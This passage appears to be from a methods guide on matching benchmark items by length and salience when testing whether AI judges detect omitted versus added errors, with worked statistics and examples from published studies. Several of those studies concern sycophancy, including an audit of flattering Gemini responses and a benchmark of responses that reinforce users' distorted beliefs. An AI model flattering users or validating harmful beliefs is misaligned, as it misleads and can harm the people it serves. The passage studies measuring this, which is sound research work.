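Suppose the original summaries in the running example average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 25, and an edit removes or adds about 10 words. The summaries with deletions then average about 90 words and those with additions about 110. The builder could match the two groups on total length, change in length or edit distance.

Total length is the number of words in the edited summary. Matching on it suits a judge that is given only the article and the edited summary, because such a judge has no access to the original summary's length. However, the matched deletions then come from longer original summaries than the matched additions. For example, a deletion and an addition that both end up at 100 words started from originals of about 110 and 90 words.

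Matching items on change in length controls for how much content the edit removed or added, so 20 words of invented content are not compared with a three-word deletion. The builder has to ignore the direction of the change, because deletions shorten a text and additions lengthen it. The total lengths of the compared items therefore still differ by about 20 words.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the edited version. It suits a benchmark with several kinds of edit because it also counts replacements, which can change a text without changing its length. Researchers often divide it by the length of the longer version. A deletion then scores slightly higher than an insertion of the same size, since removing 10 words from a 100-word text gives 0.10, while adding 10 gives 10/110, or about 0.09.

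A builder with plenty of items can match on total length and amount of editing together, but each extra requirement leaves fewer items.

### Selecting, building, stratifying or adjusting

| Method | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Select a matched subset | The items stay as they were, and the result is easy to interpret | Items without a partner drop out, and those that remain may be unusual |
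| Build matched items with neutral filler | No items drop out, and the lengths can agree exactly | Someone has to write and check the filler, which can leave a trace of its own |
| Stratify by length | Most items stay in, and the builder can see whether the gap varies with length | Each stratum is small, and a stratum with only one class is useless |
| Adjust by regression | All items stay in, and the model can include several confounds | The result depends on the model's assumptions, especially where the classes barely overlap |

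Selecting a matched subset can mean discarding most of the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compares a model's internal activity on reasoning problems and on factual questions, but length alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.994. Pairing items of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then drew on four datasets instead of two and balanced the groups within bins 10 tokens wide, which produced 400 examples from a pool of 97,477. Length still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.66, so the wider tolerance had left some of the length difference in place. A classifier based on vocabulary scored 0.99, which matching on length could not be expected to prevent.

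Adding neutral filler matches the summaries on length without discarding items. In the running example, the builder could bring every summary to about 110 words by adding 20 words of true but unimportant material to each deletion and 10 to each untouched summary. The builder would then have to write 400 pieces of filler and check that none of them restores the deleted fact. The filler also worsens the match on amount of editing, since the deletions would now have about 30 edited words and the additions 10.

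Fixing length in advance avoids a problem in interpreting the results. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses got higher sycophancy scores. The rank correlation was 0.178 over 1,200 responses and reached 0.548 within one category. The judges may have been rewarding length, or the longer responses may have contained more flattery, since praise adds words. The audit could not separate these explanations and recommends holding length fixed by construction.

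Stratifying means dividing the items into length bands, computing the gap in each band and averaging the gaps, usually weighted by the number of items. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) used four equal bands to compare a detector that uses a model's internal activity with an external judge. The detector scored higher in every band, with AUCs between 0.955 and 0.980, against 0.894 to 0.968 for the judge. Among the longest tenth of the outputs, the detector scored 0.865 and the judge 0.803, but with only 31 outputs the difference was too uncertain to interpret.

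Regression estimates the effect of the error class and the effect of length together. A simple version for the running example is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + \beta_2 L_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the judge flags summary $i$, $A_i$ is 1 for an addition and 0 for a deletion, and $L_i$ is the summary's length. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the difference between the classes at equal length, on the log-odds scale. The formula assumes that each extra word has the same effect on the log-odds in both classes, which may be false.

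The result can also depend on the scorer. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) suppressed part of the internal activity of Gemma, a Google model, and measured how far the empathy scores of its responses fell. On a trained classifier's measure of cognitive empathy, the fall was 0.199 before adjusting for length and 0.193 after, so length did not explain it, although the intervention may have changed other features of the responses. A language-model judge recorded a larger fall, but it gave higher scores to longer responses, and part of that fall was due to length.

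### Setting a tolerance and checking the balance

A tolerance is the largest difference in length that the builder accepts between compared items. Setting it too wide leaves the artefact in place, while a very narrow tolerance excludes most of the items. Chacón Sartori and García (2026) show in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* how much the choice of tolerance can affect the result. They compared two ways of selecting evidence for a question-answering system by having a language model choose the better of two answers. They set a tolerance of 200 characters before the judging and later tried others. The table shows how often the new method won.

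| Largest difference in characters | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 400 | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| 200 (set in advance) | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| 50 | 44.8% | 54.8% |

In computer science the advantage disappears as the answers become more similar in length, while in materials science most of it remains. Both results are uncertain. With a tolerance of 200 characters, the 95% intervals are 39.8% to 60.4% for computer science and 46.4% to 65.2% for materials science, so even the difference between the fields could be due to chance. Benchmark builders should fix the tolerance in advance and report results for the alternatives, because someone who chose it afterwards could pick the row of the table that suited their argument.

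Medical statistics offers a starting point. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, matched heart-attack patients who had received a statin prescription with patients who had not, using a score that combined 24 characteristics and a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations. In the running example, 0.2 standard deviations of length is five words. Austin found matches for 2,430 of the 3,049 statin patients, so matching excluded about a fifth of that group even in this large dataset.

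After matching, the builder needs to check that the classes really are similar. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference (SMD), which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. With $A$ for additions and $D$ for deletions, the formula in *Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting* (2026) becomes

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{|\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_D|}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_D^2)/2}}$$

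where $\bar{x}$ is the average length in a class and $s^2$ is the variance. Before matching, the running example has an SMD of (110 − 90)/25, or 0.8. Researchers commonly accept values below 0.10, but this is a convention with no firm empirical basis. Two classes can also have the same average and very different spreads, so it helps to report the ratio of the variances, which should be near 1, and to plot the two distributions.

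*Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010) advises using the same standard deviation in the formula before and after matching. Suppose the matched deletions average 99 words and the matched additions 101, and the standard deviation within the subset has shrunk to 15. Dividing by the original 25 gives an SMD of 0.08, while dividing by 15 gives 0.13, which understates the improvement. The review also warns against using significance tests to check balance, because a smaller sample makes any difference less significant even if the difference has not changed.

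The review also gives limits within which regression adjustment is trustworthy: an SMD below 0.25 and a variance ratio between 0.5 and 2. The full set in the running example has an SMD of 0.8, well above the limit, so the builder should match first and use regression only for the small differences that remain.

Features the builder did not match, such as article length or the position of the edit, also need checking. Some imbalance in these is normal. Austin notes that for two random samples of $n$ items each from populations with the same average, the standardized mean difference (SMD) has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. With 80 items per class that is 0.16, so about half of such pairs of samples would have an SMD larger than 0.10 in either direction by chance. But a chance imbalance can still affect the gap in that subset.

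### Matching on severity in AgentDiff

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) used edit distance to compare two groups of edits to questions for AI agents. The "meaning-bearing" edits were paraphrases and synonym substitutions. The "presentation" edits reordered sentences, changed the formatting or inserted an irrelevant sentence. All were supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, so the study measured unwanted changes in answers rather than error detection. The same matching problem arises because one group may alter more text than the other.

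The main study used ten language models, two ways of prompting them to reason and three benchmarks: GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HotpotQA for questions that combine several documents. Zhang and Guo repeated some combinations with edits from a different generator, giving 68 cells, with 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 edited versions. In each cell, they computed how often the agent's answer to the edited question differed from its answer to the original. They then subtracted the rate for presentation edits from the rate for meaning-bearing ones.

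The average edit distance, on a scale where 0 means no change, ranged from 0.078 for formatting to 0.485 for irrelevant sentences, with 0.257 for synonyms, 0.284 for reordering and 0.480 for paraphrases. Zhang and Guo sorted the edits in each cell into ten bins by distance. They kept equal numbers of the two groups from each bin, so that both had similar distributions of distance, and then recomputed the gap.

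| | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap in points | 18.90 | 19.69 |
| Median gap in points | 18.75 | 15.50 |
| Cells with a positive gap | 63 of 68 | 64 of 68 |

The amount of editing therefore does not explain the average gap. Zhang and Guo write that matching strengthened the estimate, but the mean rose by less than one point while the median fell by more than three. The larger mean therefore probably depends on a few cells with very large gaps.

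They repeated the matching with four measures of severity: edit distance, the share of words that differ between the two versions, the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, and the change in prompt length. The gaps were 18.94, 19.04, 20.09 and 20.91 points. None of these is 19.69, even though edit distance is one of the four measures, so the result may vary by up to a point between matched samples, which is as large as the rise from 18.90 to 19.69.

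The agreement among the measures suggests that the result does not depend on one definition of severity. But they all measure how much a question changed, and the two groups of edits also differed in how Zhang and Guo made and checked them. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and another model checked that the correct answer had not changed. Fixed rules produced and checked the presentation edits. If the first model sometimes changed the correct answer and the second missed it, a tested model would be right to change its answer, and matching on edit distance would not detect this.

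Other results in the paper also suggest caution about the size of the gap. The gap was 11.10 points in the 48 cells without Qwen models. A second judge reassessed 1,486 of the decisions and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It found a positive gap in 20 of 36 cells. On a model held out from the main study, the average gap was 1.08 points in the four cells where the researchers expected a gap and 0.38 points in two others.

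### Rebuilding a sycophancy benchmark with matched responses

*Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark rebuilt from matched items after the first version showed severe artefacts. The benchmark tests whether a detector identifies responses that sound caring but reinforce a user's distorted beliefs, for example by agreeing that the user is a failure. The first version contained 3,000 conversation excerpts, each labelled harmful, neutral or productive.

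A classifier given only metadata, such as the source of the excerpt and the template behind it, had a macro-F1 score of 0.9946. A judge that reads only the conversation cannot use those fields directly. More worryingly, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.94. The best of the researchers' own methods scored 0.9353, which doesn't prove that it understood the conversations in this version. A language-model judge scored 0.5876.

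For the second version, the researchers paired each of 500 user contexts with a harmful, a neutral and a productive response, making 1,500 responses in all. They matched the responses on length and on how supportive they sounded. Responses in each class averaged 62 tokens and three sentences, and the three sources contributed almost equally to every class. The researchers kept all the responses to one context in the same part of the data.

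The table gives the scores on the 306 test items. The researchers' method, DESG, uses a language model to record the user's emotions and distorted beliefs before and after the response. A simple classifier then predicts harm from these records.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.4000 |
| Surface style only | 0.4829 |
| Word and word-pair counts | 0.5025 |
| Language-model judge with a rubric | 0.3451 |
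| Text embeddings | 0.6006 |
| DESG, full version | 0.6494 |
| DESG without its directional distance measure | 0.6451 |
| DESG, state after the response only | 0.5986 |
| DESG, change in distorted beliefs only | 0.5261 |
| DESG, change in emotion only | 0.5085 |

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the task changed. The first version had three labels, while the second combined neutral and productive responses under a single "not harmful" label. Always giving the most common label would have scored a macro-F1 of only 0.22 on the first version. On the second, where a third of the items are harmful, always answering "not harmful" scores 0.40, and guessing at random in the right proportions scores about 0.50. The three artefact baselines are therefore at or near the level of guessing.

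The rebuilding seems to have removed the clues that these baselines could use. This cannot be attributed to length matching alone, because the researchers also replaced the responses, balanced the sources and matched the supportive tone. DESG still leads text embeddings by about 0.05, but with 306 test items, each score has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so that lead may be chance. The new benchmark is therefore better evidence that the rebuilding helped than that any one method is best.

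### The running example after matching

Suppose the builder of the running example selects pairs whose total lengths differ by no more than five words and whose edits are similar in size. This leaves 80 deletions and 80 additions.

| Items | Deletions flagged | Additions flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 per class | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Matched 80 per class | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
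| Remaining 120 per class | 48% | 83% | 35 points |

The standard error of the matched gap is √(0.54 × 0.46/80 + 0.76 × 0.24/80), or about 7.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 36 points. The interval excludes zero, so a difference in total length is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The fall from 30 to 22 could be chance, so it does not show that length accounted for eight points. The interval for the matched items includes 30, and the matched and remaining items differ by about 13 points with a standard error of about 9. The direction of the fall does fit a judge that is more likely to flag longer summaries. The judge flags the matched deletions more often than the deletions left out, which are shorter, and flags the matched additions less often than the additions left out, which are longer.

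But selecting pairs by length may have introduced other differences between the two classes. The matched deletions come from longer original summaries than the matched additions, and longer summaries may belong to more complicated articles or contain more minor facts whose absence is hard to notice. The builder can compare article length, topic and the position of the edit across the two classes, and can check whether the judge's false-alarm rate on untouched summaries varies with their length. The added facts may also still be more striking than the deleted ones, which matching on length would not correct. A subset of 80 pairs also has limited statistical power, so an interval that included zero would not have shown that the gap had disappeared.

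### When the change in length is part of the error

Deleting part of a text shortens it, so it is not obvious that length should be controlled. Hyojung Han (2026) faced a similar problem in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han trained a language model to answer in a shorter, plainer style and found that it gave expected warnings about financial risk about 22 points less often. Adding length to a regression reversed the sign of the effect. Han rejected this result because the training had caused the shorter answers, so adjusting for length could remove part of the effect under study and introduce new biases.

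Han instead told the original and the retrained model to write answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap between the models was 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200. Length was therefore enough to reproduce most of the original gap, although this does not prove that the training reduced the warnings by changing the length of the answers.

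For omissions, the unmatched detection rate includes any help the judge gets from the summary being shorter, while the matched rate estimates how well the judge detects a missing fact when length is not a clue. Which rate matters more depends on how omissions occur in use. If a model that leaves out a fact also tends to write a shorter summary, shortness is a legitimate clue. If the model fills the space with something less important, a benchmark of plain deletions gives the judge a clue it will not have in practice, and deletions with neutral filler are more realistic.

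The builder can check this by collecting some natural omissions and comparing their lengths with those of complete summaries of the same articles. Until then, reporting both rates is safer than treating the matched rate as a correction of the other.

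## Matching the compared items on salience

Two edits of the same length can differ greatly in how easily a reader notices them. In the running example, a false report that a minister resigned is more striking than a missing meeting date, so the builder's choice of facts may still explain the 22-point gap that remained after matching on length.

Salience, or how conspicuous the altered content is, has at least four components, and a builder can measure each one separately.

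| Component | Why it matters | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Readers expect a text to contain the main facts and to get them right | A grade from a written severity rubric |
| Position | Readers may attend more closely to some parts of a text than to others | Words before the altered content, divided by total words |
| Repetition elsewhere | A deleted fact leaves less of a hole if another sentence also states it | A count of surviving mentions |
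| Unexpectedness | An improbable statement attracts attention | Surprisal, computed with a language model |

### Measuring each component

A severity rubric is a set of grades with definitions and examples. Fox and colleagues wrote one for errors in clinical notes. The grader first asks whether a competent doctor might act differently if the error went uncorrected, then whether the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk. A yes to either question makes the error critical. An error that only weakens the note as a record is supporting, and anything else is peripheral. Graders who are unsure between two grades choose the lower one. These questions are about the error's consequences, so they work for a missing allergy as well as an invented one. For news summaries, the builder could ask whether the error would change a reader's understanding of the main event.

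Another way to measure a fact's importance is to collect several summaries of the same document and count how many mention it. In *Expect the Unexpected?*, Lin and Zeldes (2026) used scores of this kind. Each score is the number of summaries, out of five, that mention a given person or thing.

Relative position runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. The builder has to measure a deleted fact's position in the original summary, because the edited one no longer contains the fact.

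Surviving mentions are hard to count. Fox and colleagues had one language model list every place where a clinical note stated a given fact, and had a model from another family check the list. The second model amended the entries for 419 of 1,791 facts, or 23%. The notes stated 32% of the facts in more than one place. Repetition affects omissions and alterations differently. If the builder deletes a fact but a second mention survives, that mention hides the omission, and the text may not omit anything. If the builder alters a fact and a second mention keeps the true version, the text contradicts itself, which may make the error easier to notice.

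Surprisal measures how improbable a word is, given the words before it:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. The builder computes surprisal for an added fact in the edited summary and for a deleted fact in the original. Averaging surprisal over a phrase can mislead, because predictable words such as "of" and "the" lower the average. In an example from Lin and Zeldes, "the tips of the noses of the aardvarks" has a lower average surprisal (5.23) than the single word "people" (8.12). The surprisal of the most important word in the added or deleted fact may be a better guide.

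Importance and surprisal can't substitute for each other. Across 70,000 mentions of people and things in 16 genres of English, Lin and Zeldes found that important ones had surprisal only about 0.1 standard deviations higher. In a regression that also included position, phrase length and whether the phrase contained another mention, each extra point of importance was associated with slightly lower surprisal (a coefficient of −0.047).

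### Asking readers who do not expect errors

The four components are only indirect evidence of what readers notice. A direct measure is the share of people who notice an error when they review the text without knowing that it contains planted errors.

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, used this measure on a very small scale while preparing an experiment on teams of AI agents. Fukui gave a programmer and two clinical psychologists a software specification with three planted errors and asked them only to identify any problems. All three noticed something wrong with a scheme that monitored employees by default and buried the opt-out in a settings menu. Only the programmer noticed a database query that an attacker could exploit. The programmer also came close to noticing a contradiction about whether the system processed data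 immediately or once a day, but did not explicitly identify it.

With three readers, a detection rate of one in three has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 79%, which is too wide for matching. Even with ten readers per item, the detection rate for an error that half of all readers would notice has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The one-in-three result still illustrates that salience depends on the reader, so the builder should recruit people with the expertise the material requires.

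Some evidence suggests that omissions are not especially hard to notice. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of the time. With only four flawed replies, the similar rates could easily be due to which errors were chosen.

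If deletions and additions are matched on how often people notice them, any remaining gap between the two in a language-model judge's results is a difference between the judge and human readers. The method is useless for testing human detectors, because matching on the outcome removes the gap whatever its cause.

### Edit size as a substitute for salience

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) provides evidence that the size of an edit is a poor substitute for salience. Builders may be tempted to use size because salience takes work to measure, and Zhang and Guo used it when they matched on severity in AgentDiff. Mittal and Arike took 450 worked mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. The judge read the earlier steps and the rewritten step,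 then decided whether it followed.

The table shows how often o4-mini, the judge analysed in most detail, rejected the rewritten step. Similarity is the share of characters that match the original step.

| Edit | Similarity | Items | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | above 0.9 | 130 | 93.1% |
| Changed operator, such as "add" to "subtract" | above 0.9 | 117 | 94.9% |
| Minor rewrite | 0.8–0.9 | 161 | 91.3% |
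| Moderate rewrite | 0.5–0.8 | 37 | 81.1% |
| Major rewrite | below 0.5 | 5 | 100% |

The judge caught tiny changes to an operator most often and moderate rewrites least often, excluding the five major rewrites, which are too few to interpret. If larger edits were more conspicuous, detection would have risen steadily with edit size. The drop in detection for moderate rewrites depends on seven missed items, so its size is also uncertain.

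The caught and missed errors were about the same length, averaging 11.9 and 11.8 words. The caught steps had a higher density of mathematical symbols (0.235 against 0.139) and came somewhat later in the solution (an average relative position of 0.563 against 0.491). Mittal and Arike suggest that symbols give the judge something definite to check against the earlier steps. Matching these items on word count or edit distance would therefore leave a potentially important difference in place.

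However, the judge was always told which step to examine. The table therefore shows how readily it rejected a bad step, which is only part of what makes an error conspicuous in a long text. When the judges had to find the bad step in the whole solution, o4-mini found it 68.0% of the time, but it also reported an error in 40.4% of the untouched solutions.

Mittal and Arike also tested deletions. They removed random steps from the middle of the solutions and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. As the share of middle steps removed rose from 10% to 70%, o4-mini's average score fell only from 3.75 to 2.91, while the reference score from GPT-4.1, which could see the removed steps, fell from 3.47 to 2.17. Even a large deletion can be hard to notice if the remaining text reads smoothly.

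### A matching procedure, and disagreement between graders

The builder of the running example could match on salience as follows.

1. Write down the deleted or added fact for each item as a single statement.
2. Have two people grade the importance of each error with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Record the fact's relative position, its other mentions in the summary and the surprisal of its key word.
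4. Pair deletions with additions that have the same importance grade, similar values on the other measures and total lengths within the tolerance.
5. Check the balance of every measure, then repeat the matching with each grader's grades separately.

The main difficulty is that graders disagree about importance. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance:

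$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Without a rubric, two successive models from one family gave the same grade to 66% of 171 details from Fox and colleagues' clinical consultations. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59%, so the kappa was only 0.177. One model was also consistently more severe, grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting.

With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. The improvement can't all be attributed to the rubric, because the graders and the items also changed. On the original, harder comparison, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56 with the rubric. The rubric also made the graders more severe. One model graded 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric, while a model from the same family graded 51% as critical without it. Better agreement doesn't prove that the grades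 are right, but human grading gave them some support. An independent clinician agreed exactly with the rubric grades on 9 of 12 findings and differed by one grade on the other three.

Grading errors leave some of the confound in a matched subset. Suppose 80% of the additions and 30% of the deletions are truly important, and a grader correctly labels 85% of the important facts and 85% of the unimportant ones. If the builder keeps only the items graded important, 96% of the remaining additions are truly important (0.68/(0.68 + 0.03)), compared with 71% of the remaining deletions (0.255/(0.255 + 0.105)). All the kept items have the same grade, but about half of the original 50-point difference in importance remains.

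The remaining difference favours the additions, so it could look like evidence that judges are worse at detecting omissions. Averaging several graders' ratings reduces the problem if their errors are independent, but not if they share a bias, such as treating every invented fact as important.

### Severity and surviving trace in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues' benchmark of clinical notes is the most detailed attempt to grade the salience of omissions. They began with transcripts of simulated consultations, extracted the facts that a note should contain and corrected each reference note to match them. They then made 500 pairs of notes, and the two notes in each pair differed by a single error. The main evaluation used 495 pairs, with 293 omissions and 202 commissions.

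Every omission was graded on two scales, severity and trace. The severity grades are those of the rubric: critical, supporting and peripheral. The trace scale records how much of the deleted fact survives elsewhere in the note. In a complete removal, nothing survives. A fragment trace is part of the statement or something closely connected with it, and a restatement trace is a second full statement of the fact, usually under another heading.

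| Surviving trace | Critical | Supporting | Peripheral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | 85 | 36 | 29 | 150 |
| Fragment | 44 | 34 | 8 | 86 |
| Restatement | 22 | 33 | 2 | 57 |
| All | 151 | 103 | 39 | 293 |

The trace grades are also uncertain. The researchers meant each of the 151 original partial removals to leave exactly one mention, but the models that checked the notes found two or more mentions in 71 of them.

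The researchers tested eight versions of a language-model judge. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked once or combined eight answers. The table gives the pair AUC for each version.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Commissions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
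| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

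The scores range from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the eight versions only had to check whether the transcript supported the note's contents. An omission adds nothing unsupported, so low omission scores are expected from those versions. The other four are a fairer test, and they also scored far lower on omissions than on commissions. The gap persisted when the researchers ran two of the versions with a Gemini judge, which scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions.

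Salience made some difference to the best version, shown in the last row of the table. Its pair AUC by severity was 0.683 for critical omissions, 0.586 for supporting ones and 0.568 for peripheral ones. Its pair AUC by trace was 0.690 for complete removals, 0.607 for fragments and 0.526 for restatements, the last of which is close to guessing.

The two scales overlap, so neither set of figures isolates one component. Peripheral omissions had the lowest score of the three grades, even though 29 of the 39 were complete removals, the easiest kind. If only the trace mattered, their mix of traces would give a score of about 0.66. Severity therefore seems to have a separate effect, though 39 pairs is a small sample.

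The benchmark also contains 45 pairs in which the same fact is removed at two different trace levels, so importance is constant within each pair. One comparison of this kind suggested that the judge flagged complete removals more often than partial ones (p = 0.022), but the p-value was 0.54 after correction for all 24 comparisons. It is therefore unclear from these pairs how much the trace matters.

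Fox and colleagues graded importance and repetition but not position or unexpectedness, and they did not match the commissions to the omissions on any of these four features. The commissions have severity grades from an earlier version of the benchmark. At least 189 of the 202 commissions are graded critical, compared with 151 of the 293 omissions. The trace scale applies only to omissions.

The imbalance in severity probably explains only a small part of the gap between commissions and omissions. For the best version of the judge, the gap is 0.939 − 0.634, or about 0.31. It falls to 0.939 − 0.683, or about 0.26, with only the critical omissions, and to about 0.25 with only the complete removals. The commissions could still be more unexpected or better placed than the omissions, and the researchers also built the two classes differently in a few other ways.

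The gap also depends on the judge. Another judge design first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note covered each one. On almost the same pairs, its coverage score reversed the usual pattern, with a pair AUC of 0.817 on omissions and 0.665 on commissions. The salience of the facts had not changed, but a judge that checks each fact on a list does not have to detect unprompted that one is missing.

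### Other attempts at matching

No published benchmark of error detection appears to report both a length-matched and a salience-matched subset. *OMIT the Action* (2026) comes close in a different field, with a benchmark of omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action. Its scenarios, selected using disagreement among simulated moral philosophers, reveal more omission bias than randomly chosen ones. Neither the length of the scenarios nor the amount of harm they describe fully explains the difference. But the scenarios involve moral choices, so the result does not show whether a detector notices missing facts.

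Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, matched errors on importance by targeting the information that mattered most for answering each question. A language model wrote a long answer to each of 6,733 questions, and a model then removed or falsified that information. In one example, the original answer says that Geronimo belonged to the Apache tribe. The false version changes "Apache" to "Sioux", and the incomplete version leaves out the opening sentence.

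This design largely avoids disagreement between graders, because both errors should concern the same fact. It also keeps the errors in the same position and does not require the builder to discard items. A builder who can still change the running example should consider using this design, by deleting a fact from one copy of a summary and falsifying the same fact in another.

The design did not match the answers on length or amount of editing. Wanner and colleagues divided the answers to open-ended questions into small factual claims and found an average of 29.0 in the originals, 29.1 in the false versions and 20.0 in the incomplete ones. Removing one key fact therefore eliminated about nine claims, more than half of which were not vital to the question. A detector could flag the incomplete answers because they contained fewer claims, even if it missed the absence of the key fact.

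A match also needs enough items at each level. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether AI agents still followed eight formatting rules after 5 to 25 turns of conversation. A "commission constraint" is an instruction to include something, and an "omission constraint" is an instruction to leave something out, so the study concerns instruction following, not error detection.

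To rule out difficulty as an explanation, Gamage compared one instruction of each type at each difficulty level. The hard instructions were to include an incident number and to avoid bullet points. The easy ones were to end with a fixed tag and to avoid the word "however". The table shows the percentage of responses that followed each instruction at turn 25, when the conversation also contained many tool descriptions. It also includes a third hard instruction, to avoid the first person, which Gamage left out of the matched comparison.

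| Model | Include number (hard) | No bullet points (hard) | No first person (hard) | End with tag (easy) | No "however" (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 120B | 93 | 40 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 100 | 7 | 90 | 37 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gamage's conclusion that difficulty does not explain the decline in obedience to prohibitions depends on the bullet-point rule. Replacing that rule with the first-person rule reduces the gap from 80 points to zero for Mistral and from 93 points to 10 for Qwen. In the easy pair, Nemotron and Qwen followed the prohibition more often than the requirement. The data fit the simpler explanation that avoiding bullet points in a long report is hard for these models.

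Gamage assigned the difficulty levels without measuring them, although difficulty can be roughly estimated from the early turns. At turn 5, without the extra tool descriptions, Mistral included the incident number in every response but avoided bullet points in only 73% of them. The bullet-point rule was therefore already harder for Mistral when the comparison began. A convincing match would need many instructions at each level, with difficulty measured separately from the outcome.

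### When low salience is part of the phenomenon

A serious objection to matching on salience at all is that omissions may be hard to detect because missing content is inconspicuous. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, makes this point about doctors checking AI-written notes, who have to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present. If so, a subset of unusually conspicuous omissions leaves out the cases that matter most. Statisticians call this over-control, which means adjusting for something through which the cause produces its effect.

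Whether the objection succeeds depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know how many omissions a judge will miss needs the total difference, measured on errors like those in its own notes. A researcher who claims that language models find absence especially hard, beyond the difficulty of any inconspicuous error, needs the matched comparison, which measures the difference at equal salience.

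Benchmark builders can control some components of salience but not others. Importance and position are reasonable to match because they depend on the builder's choices. For example, a builder who deletes meeting dates and invents resignations has chosen facts of unequal importance, and could have chosen differently. But an omission, by definition, leaves the deleted words off the page, whichever facts the builder chooses. Builders control unexpectedness only partly, since false statements tend to be less probable than true ones, but builders can also make them more implausible than they need to be.

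As with length, the builder can check a sample of natural errors to see whether the imbalance is realistic. If models mostly omit minor facts and invent important ones, the main results should keep that imbalance, and the matched subset helps explain them.

Even the part of the gap that is not due to salience may not be a single number. Let $p_A(s)$ and $p_D(s)$ be the detection rates for additions and deletions at salience level $s$, and let $w(s)$ be the weight that the comparison gives to that level. The gap at equal salience is

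$$G = \sum_s w(s)\,[p_A(s) - p_D(s)]$$

Suppose that there are two levels of salience, with the following detection rates.

| Salience | Additions detected | Deletions detected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Low | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

If 80% of the additions and 30% of the deletions have high salience, the overall detection rates are 81% and 48.5%, a gap of 32.5 points. Weighting both classes by the additions' mix of salience gives a gap of 10 points, while weighting both by the deletions' mix gives 22.5. A matched subset has its own mix, which depends on where the two classes overlap in salience. The builder should therefore report the gap at each level of salience if there are enough items, and otherwise describe the salience of the matched items.

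### The running example after matching on length and salience

In the running example, the builder also matches the 80 length-matched items per class on salience, which leaves 60 deletions and 60 additions.

| Items | Deletions flagged | Additions flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 per class | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Matched on length, 80 per class | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| Matched on length and salience, 60 per class | 62% | 74% | 12 points |

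The standard error of the last gap is √(0.62 × 0.38/60 + 0.74 × 0.26/60), or about 8.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to 29 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one nearly as large as the original.

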